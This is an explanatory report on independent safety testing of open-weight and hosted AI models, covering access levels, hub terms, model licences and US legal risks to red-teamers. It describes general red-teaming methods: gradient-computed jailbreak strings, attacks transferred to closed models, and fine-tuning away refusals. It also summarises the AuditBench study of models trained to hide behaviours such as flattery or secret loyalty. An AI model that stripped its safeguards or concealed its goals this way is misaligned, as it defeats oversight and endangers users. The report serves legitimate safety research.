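# Independent testing of publicly hosted AI models: how the terms of hosting platforms affect safety research

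## How model hubs let outsiders test AI models

A model hub is a website where people upload artificial intelligence (AI) models for others to find, download or run. Most of the models are neural networks, and uploaders mainly share the weights, the numbers, set during training, that determine how a network turns an input into an output. An open-weight model is one whose weights other people can download and run, whatever its licence permits. Outsiders can download such a model and test how it fails without first asking the company that built it.

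The best-known hub belongs to Hugging Face, a company founded in New York in 2016. Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, trace such sites back to code hosts such as GitHub, where programmers store and share software. Hubs add functions that a plain code host lacks, above all the ability to query a model on the site. An early forerunner, the Seattle start-up Algorithmia, offered about 4,500 algorithms in 2018 and took a fee each time a customer queried one. Hugging Face is much larger, reporting 13 million users and more than 2 million public models for 2025 (Hugging Face, 2026). The chip maker Nvidia has agreed to buy the company, and in September 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, reported more than 18 million users, more than 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications (*NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, 2026). Both sets of figures come from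 interested parties, and the model counts are of uploads, many of which may never have been tested.

### What a visitor can do there

Each model on a hub has a repository, a page that holds the model's files, their version history and a description called the model card. According to Hugging Face's documentation, the uploader uses the card to state what the model is for, which languages it handles, how it scored on evaluations and what limitations and biases it has. The developer usually writes the card, so testers can treat it as a list of claims to check.

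Testers can also download a model's weights and run it on their own machines as often as they like, without anyone else seeing their prompts. Some repositories are gated, so visitors must accept conditions or wait for the uploader to approve a request before downloading the files.

Large models need expensive hardware, so hubs also offer ways to try a model without downloading it. An uploader can add a text box to the model's page, and users can build browser-based demo apps, which Hugging Face calls Spaces. For heavier use, a tester can write a program that sends requests to an inference provider, a company that runs open-weight models on its own machines and returns the answers for free or for a charge. Each repository also has a public discussion page where testers can post their findings and the uploader can reply.

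Gorwa and Veale recount an example from 2022. The YouTuber Yannic Kilcher took GPT-J, an existing open language model, trained it further on more than 130 million posts from a notoriously hateful message board, and uploaded the result to Hugging Face as GPT-4chan. Visitors could download it with one click or try it in the browser. A graduate student tested it four times with harmless tweets from their own feed. In the first trial, one of the replies consisted only of a racial slur. In the third, the model expanded what the student remembered as a single sentence about climate change into an antisemitic conspiracy theory. The student reported this on the model's discussion page, and within three days of the upload Hugging Face's chief executive was arguing there about what to do. The company later blocked access to the model. Four prompts are too few to measure how often a model produces hate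 speech, but they showed that this one did so without provocation, and the student could run them without anyone's permission.

### Red-teaming, audits and independence

The student did a very small piece of red-teaming, which means deliberately searching for inputs or conditions that make a system fail or cause harm. The practice comes from computer security, where a friendly team attacks a network to find its weaknesses before an enemy does. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes the aim of AI red-teaming as coverage, a view of the whole range of harms a system could do, and concedes that the discipline has no coherent theory yet. A red team learns much less from finding nothing than from finding a failure, because it may have looked in the wrong places.

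An audit is a structured check of a system against stated criteria, with a reported result. An auditor has to say what she tested for and how the system did, even when it did well. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reserves the phrase "frontier AI auditing" for checks that rest on deep access to a company's non-public information and that cover the company's practices as well as its models. Very little of what happens on a hub would count as an audit by that definition, but a great deal can in the wider sense, such as a study that runs the same 500 questions on ten downloaded models and publishes the error rates.

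A strictly independent tester is one whom the model's developer or host does not choose, pay or control. Few people who test the leading commercial models before release meet that standard. The companies that build these models largely decide what is tested, who tests it, who pays and what the public hears about it, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to place outside evaluators inside their laboratories with privileges like those of employees. This gives the evaluators much more to look at, but unlike testers who use a hub, they still need an invitation. Kalkar and colleagues report that disputes over publishing the findings have already begun.

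### Three things that "access" can mean

Whether a test is possible at all depends on what the tester has in hand. People speak loosely of "access" to a model when they may mean the ability to query it, possession of its weights, or possession of its training data and documentation. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sorted the common tests by the access each one needs. In plainer words, their sorting looks like this:

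| What the tester has | Tests that become possible |
|---|---|
| The ability to query the model | Running sets of test questions; writing attacks by hand; automated searches for harmful answers that use only the model's outputs; trying out attacks developed on a different model |
| The weights | All of the above; attacks computed from the model's gradients; attacks on its internal states; study of its internal mechanisms; further training to bring out hidden abilities |
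| Training data, code and documentation | Searching the data for illegal, biased or copyrighted material; reviewing how the developer trained the model; aiming new tests at gaps in the developer's own; reusing the developer's code |

Querying a model is usually called black-box access, and holding its weights is called white-box access. Levels of access in between are called grey-box. For example, some services return each answer with the probabilities the model gave to the words it might have used, and a tester can use those to guide a search for failures.

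A tester can query a model with only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so she can prove that a failure exists by finding one but cannot prove that none exists. Casper and colleagues add that querying is poor at finding rare failures such as backdoors, where a model behaves normally until its input contains a secret trigger. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the answers do show how the system behaves in use, and it treats querying as the minimum an informative audit needs. The two positions are compatible, since Casper and colleagues are describing what that minimum misses.

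A tester who has a model's weights can compute gradients, which measure how much the output would change for each small change in the input or in the model's internal values. Someone trying to make a model comply with a forbidden request can use gradients, instead of guesswork, to find the changes to the wording that push it furthest towards compliance, make them, and repeat. The resulting strings often look like gibberish, and a person typing prompts by hand would rarely find them. Weights on a hub can also help people test models that aren't hosted there, because attacks computed on one model can work on another. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, closed models of 2023, came from researchers who had computed them on an open model and then tried them on the closed ones.

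A tester who has the weights can also examine the model's internal states. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear. Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot answers conservatives and liberals differently. She can query it and collect examples, but they may not be typical. With the weights, she can also test whether a classifier can tell from the model's internal states which kind of user is speaking. If no classifier can, she has stronger evidence that the model does not slant its answers that way.

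Testers can also fine-tune a finished model, which means training it a little further on new examples. This changes the weights and produces a derivative model. Testers use fine-tuning to find out what a model could do without its safety training, which matters for open-weight models because anyone who downloads one can remove that training the same way. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety measures. Hubs also host derivative models that someone has altered to stop them refusing harmful requests, known as "abliterated" or "uncensored" models.

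Later work mostly supports this ranking of access. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) also conclude that white-box access allows the most accurate evaluations, though Casper is a co-author and the paper is a review of other people's results. They classify ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box access because a developer can offer it as a service without sharing the weights.

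For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and was also trained not to confess it. The researchers then had an AI agent try to discover each version's hidden behaviour, gave it one additional tool at a time, and counted the runs in which one of its ten final guesses was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary chat alone and 58.0 per cent with the best tool. That tool only queried the model, using a helper model to write many varied scraps of text for the target to continue. Tools that read or altered the model's internal states raised the average from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on one of the easier groups of versions, but elsewhere they made little difference or reduced success. One of them,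 meant to make the target more honest, lowered the overall rate to 22.3 per cent.

So the tests that need a model's weights do not always find the most. However, Sheshadri and colleagues saw the agent neglect some tools and mistake noise for signal in others, and a skilled human might do better with them. Access to weights also still matters. The most effective tool feeds the model raw text without the markers that normally frame a chat. Anyone running their own copy can do this, but a customer of a hosted service can do it only if the service allows it. The researchers also could not have built their 56 test models without weights to train.

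A developer can publish a model's weights while withholding its training data and documentation, from which testers can learn things they can't learn from the weights. Casper and colleagues mention two teams that searched widely used training datasets and found hateful, sexual and child-abuse material that earlier users had overlooked. For most models on a hub, testers have only what the uploader chose to put in the model card. Brundage and colleagues count training data as part of "white-box access", whereas Casper and colleagues put it in a separate category, "outside-the-box access", so testers who report white-box access may or may not have had the training data.

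### Closed models

The weights of a closed model, unlike those of an open-weight model, stay on the developer's servers. To test a closed model, an outsider opens an account, accepts the developer's conditions, and sends prompts through an app or a programming interface. Because the developer runs this channel, it can record each prompt, limit how many the tester sends, replace the model with a new version halfway through a study, or close the account. Some researchers say they fear having their accounts closed.

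Commercial services often place filters between the user and the model, so an outside tester cannot always tell whether the model declined to answer or a filter blocked the answer. Charnock and colleagues warn that such safeguards can hide a model's capabilities, and that query limits may leave too few answers for reliable statistics. They also point out that repeating another tester's work requires the same model to stay available after newer ones have replaced it. A downloaded copy stays available for as long as the tester keeps the files.

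Evaluators invited by the developer can get more access, but the developer sets the schedule. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. The external evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, according to Charnock and colleagues.

### Four layers of rules

A tester who uses a hub does not need the developer's permission but must still follow rules from up to four sources.

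Platform terms are the hub's terms of service and the policies they incorporate, including its content policy, the rules on what users may upload. Hugging Face had no content policy that fitted GPT-4chan in 2022; it now directs users to a code of conduct and a set of content guidelines. The hub can remove or disable a repository that breaks the terms, which is called a takedown. The model licence is the set of conditions that the developer attaches to the model, and it still applies to copies that have left the hub. An inference provider has its own terms for people who send requests to its machines, and these matter only to testers who use one. The law applies throughout. It can also help testers, for example through a safe harbour, a promise or legal rule that good-faith testing within set limits will not lead to a lawsuit, a prosecution or an account ban.

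A test can be illegal even when the hub's terms and the model's licence allow it, and neither the hub nor the developer can give permission for it. For example, a tester may want to know whether an open-weight image model can produce sexual images of children, so that she can warn the hub if it can. If the hub's terms restrict only what she uploads and the licence sets no conditions on use, she can download the model and run it without breaking either. No inference provider's terms apply, because she runs it on her own computer. But if the model produces such an image, she has made illegal material, and in many countries her reasons are no defence. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, call these strict-liability cases. They found that only one of the 12 systems they surveyed for reporting AI flaws and incidents gave any guidance on such material.

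## Finding out which terms apply to a test

Suppose a university researcher wants to test how reliably an open-weight model refuses dangerous requests. She plans to download the model from Hugging Face, try to get past its refusals with prompts, fine-tune a copy until it stops refusing, publish her results, and upload the altered copy so that others can check them. She first needs to read at least two contracts, Hugging Face's terms and the model's licence, and a third if another company runs the model for her. Each contract may allow some of these steps and forbid others, and Hugging Face may allow a step that the model's developer forbids.

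### Hugging Face's terms of service

Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022) bear an effective date of 15 September 2022, but Hugging Face has since edited the text without changing that date. ConductAtlas is a commercial service that archives companies' terms and tracks changes to them. Its *Hugging Face Terms of Service* shows the same date on a version captured in May 2026, which was still current in October 2026. ConductAtlas (2026) compared captures from March and May 2026 and found that Hugging Face had renamed its "Expert Support" as "Enterprise Support". An older copy with the same date offers an "Inference API" where the 2026 captures have "Inference Providers". These edits make no difference to a tester, but because the printed date does not identify the text, she should save a copy on the day she relies on it.

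Nothing in these terms forbids anyone to test a model or publish the results. Hugging Face describes the hub as a place to "build, benchmark, share, version and deploy" models, and benchmarking is a kind of testing. The confidentiality clause covers what the company and a customer tell each other about their contract, and someone who downloads a public model doesn't receive any such information. Users must also follow Hugging Face's other policies, the supplemental terms for any particular service, and the law, so a tester who pays for one of the company's services has to check that service's terms for further limits.

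Hugging Face may remove uploaded content "at any time, at our sole discretion, if we have a concern" about it. The company does not define "concern" and need not show that the uploader broke a rule. Content includes text and data as well as models, so the researcher could lose her altered model, her test prompts and her comments on other people's pages.

Hugging Face may also close a tester's account "with or without cause", and with or without notice. After a cancellation, it promises to make reasonable efforts to delete the user's own repositories, public and private, within 90 days. A tester who keeps her only records in a private repository could lose them. But the terms do not require her to delete models she has already downloaded, so the risk is mainly to her uploads.

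Hugging Face can change the terms by posting a new version. The changes take effect ten days later, and anyone who keeps using the site after that has accepted them. The company does not promise to write to each user, so the terms could change during a six-month study without the researchers noticing. The sensible time to check them again is just before an upload.

The content policy, which is part of the contract, lists the material that the hub restricts. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, the current version is dated 10 April 2025 and bans, among other things, all sexual material involving minors. It also requires uploaders to take steps beforehand to reduce the risk that others could use their content to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. ConductAtlas appears to label this duty as applying to Australian users, so testers elsewhere should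 check whether it applies to them. It could matter a good deal to someone who uploads a model with its refusals trained away, since such a model is more likely to produce that material than the original. The duty does not apply to a copy kept on the tester's own machine.

Some restrictions concern conduct on the site. ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* quotes a ban on using proxies, Tor and similar tools to get round the hub's restrictions, so a tester who reaches a download limit should not disguise where her requests come from. The same list covers malicious code.

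A tester cannot assume that Hugging Face will allow an upload just because its content policy doesn't mention it. In a passage quoted in ConductAtlas' *Broad Discretionary Moderation for Evolving ML Content*, Hugging Face reserves the right to moderate other kinds of content as machine learning develops, and says it holds "consent as a core value" when it does so. An uploader can rely little on that principle in a dispute, because the terms of service rank above the content policy. Any separately signed contract comes first, followed by the supplemental terms, the terms of service and then other policies. If the content policy promised more restraint than the terms of service, the terms would normally prevail.

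### Which licence covers the model

Anyone who makes a repository public on Hugging Face grants every other user a "perpetual, irrevocable" licence to use, copy, share and alter its contents through the company's services. Read alone, this clause seems to settle most of the researcher's questions, because it would let her alter the developer's public model and share the result.

A researcher can't rely on the broad grant, because Hugging Face also specifies that content released under "a reasonable and customary license" stays under that licence when other people access, distribute or use it. The company gives open-source licences as an example but doesn't otherwise define the phrase. Someone might argue that an unusually restrictive licence is not customary, so the broad grant overrides it. That would be a weak basis for a research project, because Hugging Face also makes downloads subject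 to any terms that accompany them.

The broad grant also covers only the rights that the uploader holds. A hobbyist who reposts one of Meta's Llama models without the licence does not free other people from Meta's conditions, and breaks Hugging Face's rule against removing references to a licence. A tester using a derivative model should therefore trace it back to the original developer and read the licence at each step.

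If a model has no licence, the broad grant in the platform's terms is the best permission a tester has. That grant covers use "through our Services and functionalities", but it is unclear whether this includes running a downloaded copy on the tester's own computer.

The grant also applies to her uploads. If she publishes her altered model, she cannot later withdraw the permission she gave, even by deleting the repository.

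The model card, often the first thing a visitor reads, may list uses that the developer calls out of scope. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman's 2024 analysis of the rules set by 30 developers, points out that model cards are not enforceable contracts and that licences generally do not refer to them. If a card describes the model as unsuitable for medical advice, for example, a tester may still ask it medical questions to see how badly it does, unless the licence forbids such questions.

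Someone who tests through an inference provider also needs to read that company's terms. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* warns that hosting companies may add terms. For example, Nvidia offers one of Meta's models for trial on its page *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, and Nvidia's own trial terms govern the service.

### Permissive licences

The easiest licences for a tester are the standard open-source ones. The Apache 2.0 licence gives everyone a lasting right to copy, alter and share the work for any purpose. People who share it must include the licence and mark the files they changed. The MIT licence is shorter, and its main condition is that every copy include its notice. Neither licence lists forbidden uses or mentions refusals or safety measures.

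Two large developers have recently released models under Apache 2.0 after years of writing their own licences. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) announced the change for the Gemma models and praised the licence's "well-understood terms for modification, reuse, and further development". Meta followed in August with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model (Hugging Face, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer*, 2026). In *Introducing Muse Glimmer* (2026), the software developer Willison welcomed this as a step up from "the janky Llama licenses of old".

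Neither change applies to older models. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* (2026), last modified on 1 April 2026, still govern the Gemma models listed in their appendix, while Gemma 4 has a separate licence. Anyone who uses, alters or shares any part of a listed model, including through a hosted service, accepts these terms, which incorporate further conditions by reference. Two testers working on "Gemma" may therefore have to follow quite different rules, so a researcher needs to know the exact name and version of her model before she looks for its licence.

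### Meta's Llama licence and use policy

Under Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025), users may "use, reproduce, distribute, copy, create derivative works of, and make modifications to" the models. Fine-tuning is a modification, and as between the tester and Meta, the tester owns the modified version.

Those rights depend on users following a separate acceptable use policy, which Meta makes part of the contract. Using the model counts as agreement, so nobody has to sign anything or click a button. If the researcher accepts on behalf of her university, she needs the authority to bind it, which she may well not have.

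The most important clause for her plan is in Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025). Users agree not to take, or help with, any action to "intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures". Refusals that Meta has trained into a model are safety measures in the ordinary sense of the term, and fine-tuning a copy until it stops refusing removes them. The policy makes no exception for research. Meta's *Acceptable Use Policy* for Llama 3.2, an earlier family of models, already contained the clause. A user has copied that policy to Hugging Face.

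The clause could be read more narrowly. It appears in a list headed "Violate the law or others' rights", so perhaps it covers only removals that break a law or violate someone's rights. A researcher who removes the refusals from a copy of the model on her own machine and shows it to no one has arguably done neither. Meta also gives an address for reporting risky content that the model generates, which makes little sense unless it expects people to come across such content.

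This argument is stronger for prompts than for fine-tuning, since people can find and report risky content without altering the model. In its FAQ, Meta also invites researchers whose planned use is "currently prohibited", or who need clarification, to send a detailed request, which it will consider case by case. So Meta evidently thinks its rules can prohibit research. For this one step, a tester who could download the model without asking Meta has to send it a request describing her test of its own model.

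Other rules in use policies depend on the user's purpose, so it helps a tester to look for words about purpose. Suppose she wants to measure how readily a model writes false news stories. Klyman found that some developers, including AI21 Labs and Inflection, ban misinformation outright, which would rule out her test. The Technology Innovation Institute, which makes the Falcon models, bans only verifiable disinformation meant to cause harm, so its policy would allow the test. Meta bans creating disinformation under the heading "Intentionally deceive or mislead others", and its FAQ defines disinformation as false information that is meant to mislead people or does mislead them. Meta's rule probably allows the test too, because stories that never leave the laboratory mislead nobody.

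The rules also differ between Llama versions. A tester might want to train a small classifier on a model's answers to detect harmful ones automatically. According to Meta's FAQ, the licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 restrict using answers to train any other AI model. From Llama 3.1 onwards, Meta allows this with attribution. If the tester shares a model trained or improved this way, its name must begin with "Llama".

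Meta may end the licence if a user breaks any of its terms, and the user must then stop using the model and delete it. A tester would then lose the copy that others might ask her to re-run. Meta's terms are much harsher than Hugging Face's, under which she can lose her account but keep her downloads.

A model's terms can change after a tester has downloaded it. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) shows that on 13 August 2026 Meta edited the web addresses in its published Llama 3 licence, including the one for the use policy. That edit was harmless, but the Llama 4 licence also refers to the use policy by web address, and neither document makes clear whether a downloader must follow the policy as it stood on the day of download or as it stands now. A tester should save dated copies of the licence and the policy.

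### The limit for people in the EU

Meta does not grant the licence's main rights over multimodal Llama 4 models, which handle images as well as text, to individuals domiciled in the European Union or to companies with their principal place of business there. Nvidia's page for Llama 4 Scout describes the Llama 4 collection as "natively multimodal". The restriction applies to the model itself, so it covers tests that use only text.

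Which terms apply to a tester can depend on her employer. Meta's FAQ allows an EU resident who works directly for a company based outside the EU to use the models for that company's work, but not for her own purposes. The FAQ doesn't make clear whether a researcher at a public university in the EU may use them, because the university is neither an individual nor, in the usual sense, a company. The restriction doesn't apply to end users of a product built on the models, so the researcher could still test such a product through its interface, but she wouldn't have access to the weights.

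### Responsible-AI licences and the guardrail clause

Some developers use a responsible-AI licence, of which OpenRAIL is the best-known family. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* says that the company promotes these licences and gives the language model BLOOM and the BigCode project as examples. An OpenRAIL licence allows people to use, alter and share a model, but it lists forbidden uses, and anyone who passes the model on must bind the next user to the same list. The standard lists cover what people do with a model, such as exploiting minors or spreading falsehoods to harm someone, and do not single out the removal of refusals. A tester who fine-tunes a copy and keeps it to herself is therefore less likely to break the terms than she would be under Meta's policy, although her test prompts may still come close to a listed use. Klyman notes that the legality of enforcing such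 restrictions is untested.

An earlier version of Nvidia's open model licence was worded so that users automatically lost the right to use a model if they bypassed its safety guardrails, whereas under the Llama licence Meta has to decide to terminate.

How far the guardrail clause reached depends on what counts as a guardrail. A filter that ships alongside a model and blocks bad answers surely does. Refusals trained into the weights serve the same purpose, but a tester could argue that they are part of the model's behaviour and that training the model further does not "bypass" them. If that argument failed, she could lose her licence. The clause comes from an earlier version of the licence, so anyone testing an Nvidia model should first check which version its repository names.

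### One plan under three licences

The table shows how three of these licences apply to the researcher's plan if she is outside the EU and runs the model on her own computer.

| Step | Apache 2.0 | Llama 4 licence and use policy | Nvidia's open model licence, earlier text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the model and question it | Clear: no limits on use | Clear for ordinary questions ("use"); unclear for attempts to break its refusals ("circumvent") | Clear for ordinary questions; unclear whether a clever prompt bypasses a guardrail |
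| Train away its refusals as a test | Clear: users may "prepare Derivative Works" | Forbidden on the plain reading: "remove usage restrictions or other safety measures" | Forbidden in effect, if refusals are guardrails: bypassing them ended the user's rights |
| Publish the results | Clear: no limits on publication | Clear for the findings, which no clause restricts; unclear for a working recipe ("facilitate any action") | Clear for the findings: the guardrail clause concerned bypassing, not reporting |
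| Upload the altered model | Clear, with the licence and a note of the changes | Forbidden on the plain reading: "allow others to use", "facilitate any action" | Forbidden in effect: the user had no rights left under which to share it |

Publishing is the step with the fewest obstacles, but under Meta's policy, whether it is allowed depends on how much detail the paper includes. A table of failure rates doesn't help anyone remove a safety measure, but the training data and settings that removed the refusals might, and careful readers will want those details.

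The hub can refuse to host an upload even where the licence clearly allows it. An Apache licence is between the developer and the researcher, so Hugging Face can still remove her altered model if it has a concern.

### How lawyers treat an unclear answer

When a clause is unclear, a researcher may decide to go ahead, but her university's lawyer is more likely to advise waiting, because the university gains little from any one test and would be responsible for a breach. Both contracts also shift costs onto the user. Hugging Face users agree to cover claims and legal fees arising from their use of the service, and Llama users agree to cover other people's claims against Meta arising from their use of the models.

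Under the Llama licence, the licensee can be the employer as well as the individual. If a company's products run on Llama 4 and an employee modifies a copy at work so that it no longer refuses requests, Meta could treat that as a breach by the company and end the licence its products depend on.

The lawyer can write to Meta and wait for an answer, cut the fine-tuning and the upload from the plan, or suggest switching to a model licensed under Apache 2.0. Switching makes little difference if the study is about how refusals work in general, but tests of another model can't establish whether Llama 4 is safe.

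Klyman argues that use policies can discourage red-teamers, and he cites a study of seven major developers with such policies, none of which fully exempted researchers. He adds that some developers of open models leave out use restrictions because these could discourage safety research. This is good evidence that developers take the problem seriously, but it doesn't show how many tests were abandoned, so the size of the effect is unknown. The policies probably deter mostly people who ask a lawyer first, since someone who uploads abliterated models under a pseudonym is unlikely to have read the licence.

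## What a tester risks by breaking the terms

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes her copy of Llama 4 until it stops refusing requests, which Meta's use policy appears to forbid, and publishes the results under her own name. A company could close an account she depends on. Meta could sue her for breach of contract or copyright infringement. She could also face a lawsuit or a criminal charge under computer-crime law.

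Companies do close researchers' accounts. But in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2024) wrote that they knew of no developer that had sued for damages or an injunction over its terms of use, even where people had openly used image models to make fake nude pictures of real women.

### Losing an account

Most of what outsiders know about account closures comes from Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. They knew of suspensions by OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney during public-interest research, with the most by Midjourney. In the one case they describe, an artist was testing whether Midjourney's image model copied existing works. The company repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or explanation. The lost subscriptions soon cost hundreds of dollars, and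 the company also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard to open new accounts. Longpre and colleagues withhold most of the other cases to protect the researchers involved, so the paper doesn't show how common suspensions are.

A suspension can disrupt more than one study, because researchers often use the same account for other work. It matters much less to researchers who have already downloaded a model, which Longpre and colleagues give as one reason so many red-teamers choose Llama. They could still lose their approvals for gated models or their accounts with inference providers.

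### Computer-crime law

The main US statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. It punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or who "exceed authorized access", and it lets companies sue over the same conduct. For years many courts took the latter to cover anyone who used a website in a way its owner had forbidden, which meant that breaking a company's terms of service could be a federal crime.

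In *Sandvig v. Barr*, academics wanted to test whether hiring websites discriminated by race or sex. They planned to create fictitious job seekers and employers, which the sites' terms prohibited, and they asked a federal court in Washington to rule that prosecuting them would violate their freedom of speech. In March 2020 the court found that it didn't need to answer the constitutional question, because breaking a public website's terms was not a crime under the Act. The ruling favored testers, but other courts did not have to follow it.

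The Supreme Court took up the same phrase a year later in *Van Buren v. United States*. Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had used his valid login to look up a licence plate in a police database in return for money. The Court held that people exceed authorised access under the Act when they enter parts of a computer that are closed to them. Van Buren was entitled to use the database, so he had not exceeded his access, whatever his reason for using it.

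Henderson and Lemley conclude that a company can no longer sue under the Act merely because someone broke a public website's terms. This goes slightly further than the Court, which left open in a footnote whether a written rule can put part of a computer off limits or whether that takes a technical barrier, such as a password.

A tester who runs a model on her own computer needs nobody's authorisation to use it, so the question of unauthorised access hardly arises. Some scholars have argued that a refusal is a barrier to access, and that getting past it means entering a forbidden part of the model. Henderson and Lemley find this a stretch even when someone fine-tunes the refusals away, because the developer has already given her all the model's weights.

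The argument is stronger when the model runs on somebody else's machine, such as an inference provider's. Henderson and Lemley still doubt that a cleverly worded question counts as hacking, since it doesn't break any code or forge a password. But when the *New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss claims, arguing in part that the newspaper had "hacked" ChatGPT to obtain its evidence.

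A tester takes a larger risk if she gets round a barrier to reach a model. Using a colleague's login to download a gated model, or opening a new account after a company has told her to stay away, is much closer to what the Act forbids than anything she does with the model afterwards. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a firm had acted without authorisation when it kept collecting data from Facebook after receiving a letter ordering it to stop.

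The Justice Department added some protection in May 2022, when it told federal prosecutors that "good-faith security research should not be charged" under the Act. It defined such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to improve security or safety. The policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or companies that want to sue, and the department can withdraw it. It also covers only security flaws, so a test that gets a hosted chatbot to reveal other users' messages would probably qualify, but it is much less clear that a test for racist answers would.

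### The refused copyright exemption

Testers have also worried about section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids getting round technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Its usual targets are people who break the encryption on films or games. A model may have memorised copyrighted text, and its developer may have trained it to refuse to reproduce that text. If a court treated the refusal as an access control, a tester who got past it could have broken section 1201. Breaking it wilfully for commercial gain is a crime.

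Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions from this section on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, the head of the US Copyright Office. In the round that ended in 2024, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption for research into bias in generative AI. According to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), it would also have let researchers share their methods and findings. The proposal grew to cover "trustworthiness" research in general, including tests for sexually explicit and infringing outputs. The Justice Department supported it, as did the Hacking Policy Council (2024), which noted that many people had signed a letter about the lack of clear legal protection. Opponents replied that the petitioners had not shown that the research itself would avoid infringing copyright.

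In October 2024 the Register, Shira Perlmutter, recommended against the exemption, and the Librarian followed her advice. She accepted that the research was important but said that Congress or another agency might be better placed to address it. Her main reason, quoted in Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, was that the harms researchers described came from "third-party control of online platforms" rather than section 1201. An exemption from section 1201 would not, for instance, restore a tester's account if Midjourney suspended it.

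The refusal did not make AI red-teaming illegal. According to Henderson and Lemley, the Office thought that neither getting past a model's guardrails nor fine-tuning them away counts as circumvention under section 1201, so researchers did not need an exemption. Courts may disagree with the Office, so an exemption would have protected researchers more firmly than a favourable opinion does.

Someone who downloads an openly released model faces even less risk under section 1201, because she didn't bypass any access control to get the weights and no platform controls what she does with them. The case is harder if the model is gated and she bypasses the gate.

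The U.S. Copyright Office (2026) invited petitions for the next round on 9 June 2026, and its page *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) lists 28 October 2026 as the date of the notice of proposed rulemaking. The 2024 refusal stands until that round ends.

### Whether a developer could enforce its licence

The researcher's plan most clearly conflicts with Meta's licence, so she needs to know whether Meta could enforce that licence. Henderson and Lemley doubt that developers could enforce many such restrictions in American courts.

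Henderson and Lemley start with copyright. When someone breaks an ordinary software licence, the owner can say that the licence allowed copying only on certain conditions, so copying the program without meeting them infringed copyright. This works only if the owner has a copyright, and they think that model weights probably don't qualify.

One reason is that American copyright protects works made by humans. The developer chooses the data and the training method, but an automated process sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up. The Copyright Office refuses to register images produced by an AI system from a written prompt alone, because the system, not the user, determines the details. Henderson and Lemley think the same reasoning applies to weights.

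Weights may also fall outside copyright because copyright does not protect procedures, systems or methods of operation, and weights are in effect instructions for turning inputs into outputs. Courts do protect compiled computer programs, whose ones and zeros are just as unreadable as weights, but Henderson and Lemley argue that a compiled program is a translation of code that a programmer wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights.

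A developer might also claim copyright in its selection of training data. American law protects a collection only if someone selected or arranged its contents creatively, and taking almost everything available on the internet hardly meets that test. The software that runs a model is probably protected, but the tester can usually run the weights with other software.

Without a copyright, Meta would have to rely on contract, and would first have to show that the tester had agreed to its terms. That is easy if she clicked "accept" at Meta's official repository, and harder if she downloaded a copy that a stranger had re-uploaded without the licence. A contract binds only the people who made it, so the stranger may have broken Meta's terms without binding anyone else to them. However, a researcher who has published three papers on Llama would have trouble convincing a judge that she did not know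 it had a licence.

Even a valid contract might be unenforceable, because federal copyright law overrides, or "pre-empts", some claims under state law, including contract claims that would recreate copyright where Congress chose not to grant it. American courts disagree about how far pre-emption goes. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court in Chicago held that copyright law generally does not pre-empt a simple two-party contract, because the contract binds only its parties while copyright binds everyone.

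The federal appeals court in New York has been less willing to allow claims for breach of contract. Genius, a website that publishes song lyrics, accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. Genius did not own the lyrics, and in 2022 the court rejected the claim because it amounted to a copyright claim. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge in California rejected a similar claim by the social network X against a company that had collected posts from the site. He objected that X was trying to set up a "private copyright system" through standard terms imposed on hundreds of millions of people.

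These cases are most useful to testers accused of breaking a ban on copying or competing. Rules against harmful uses are more likely to survive because they can protect other interests. A rule against impersonating people, for example, protects privacy rather than control over copies. Henderson and Lemley accept that courts may enforce some narrow rules of this kind, and think enforcing some of them would be desirable.

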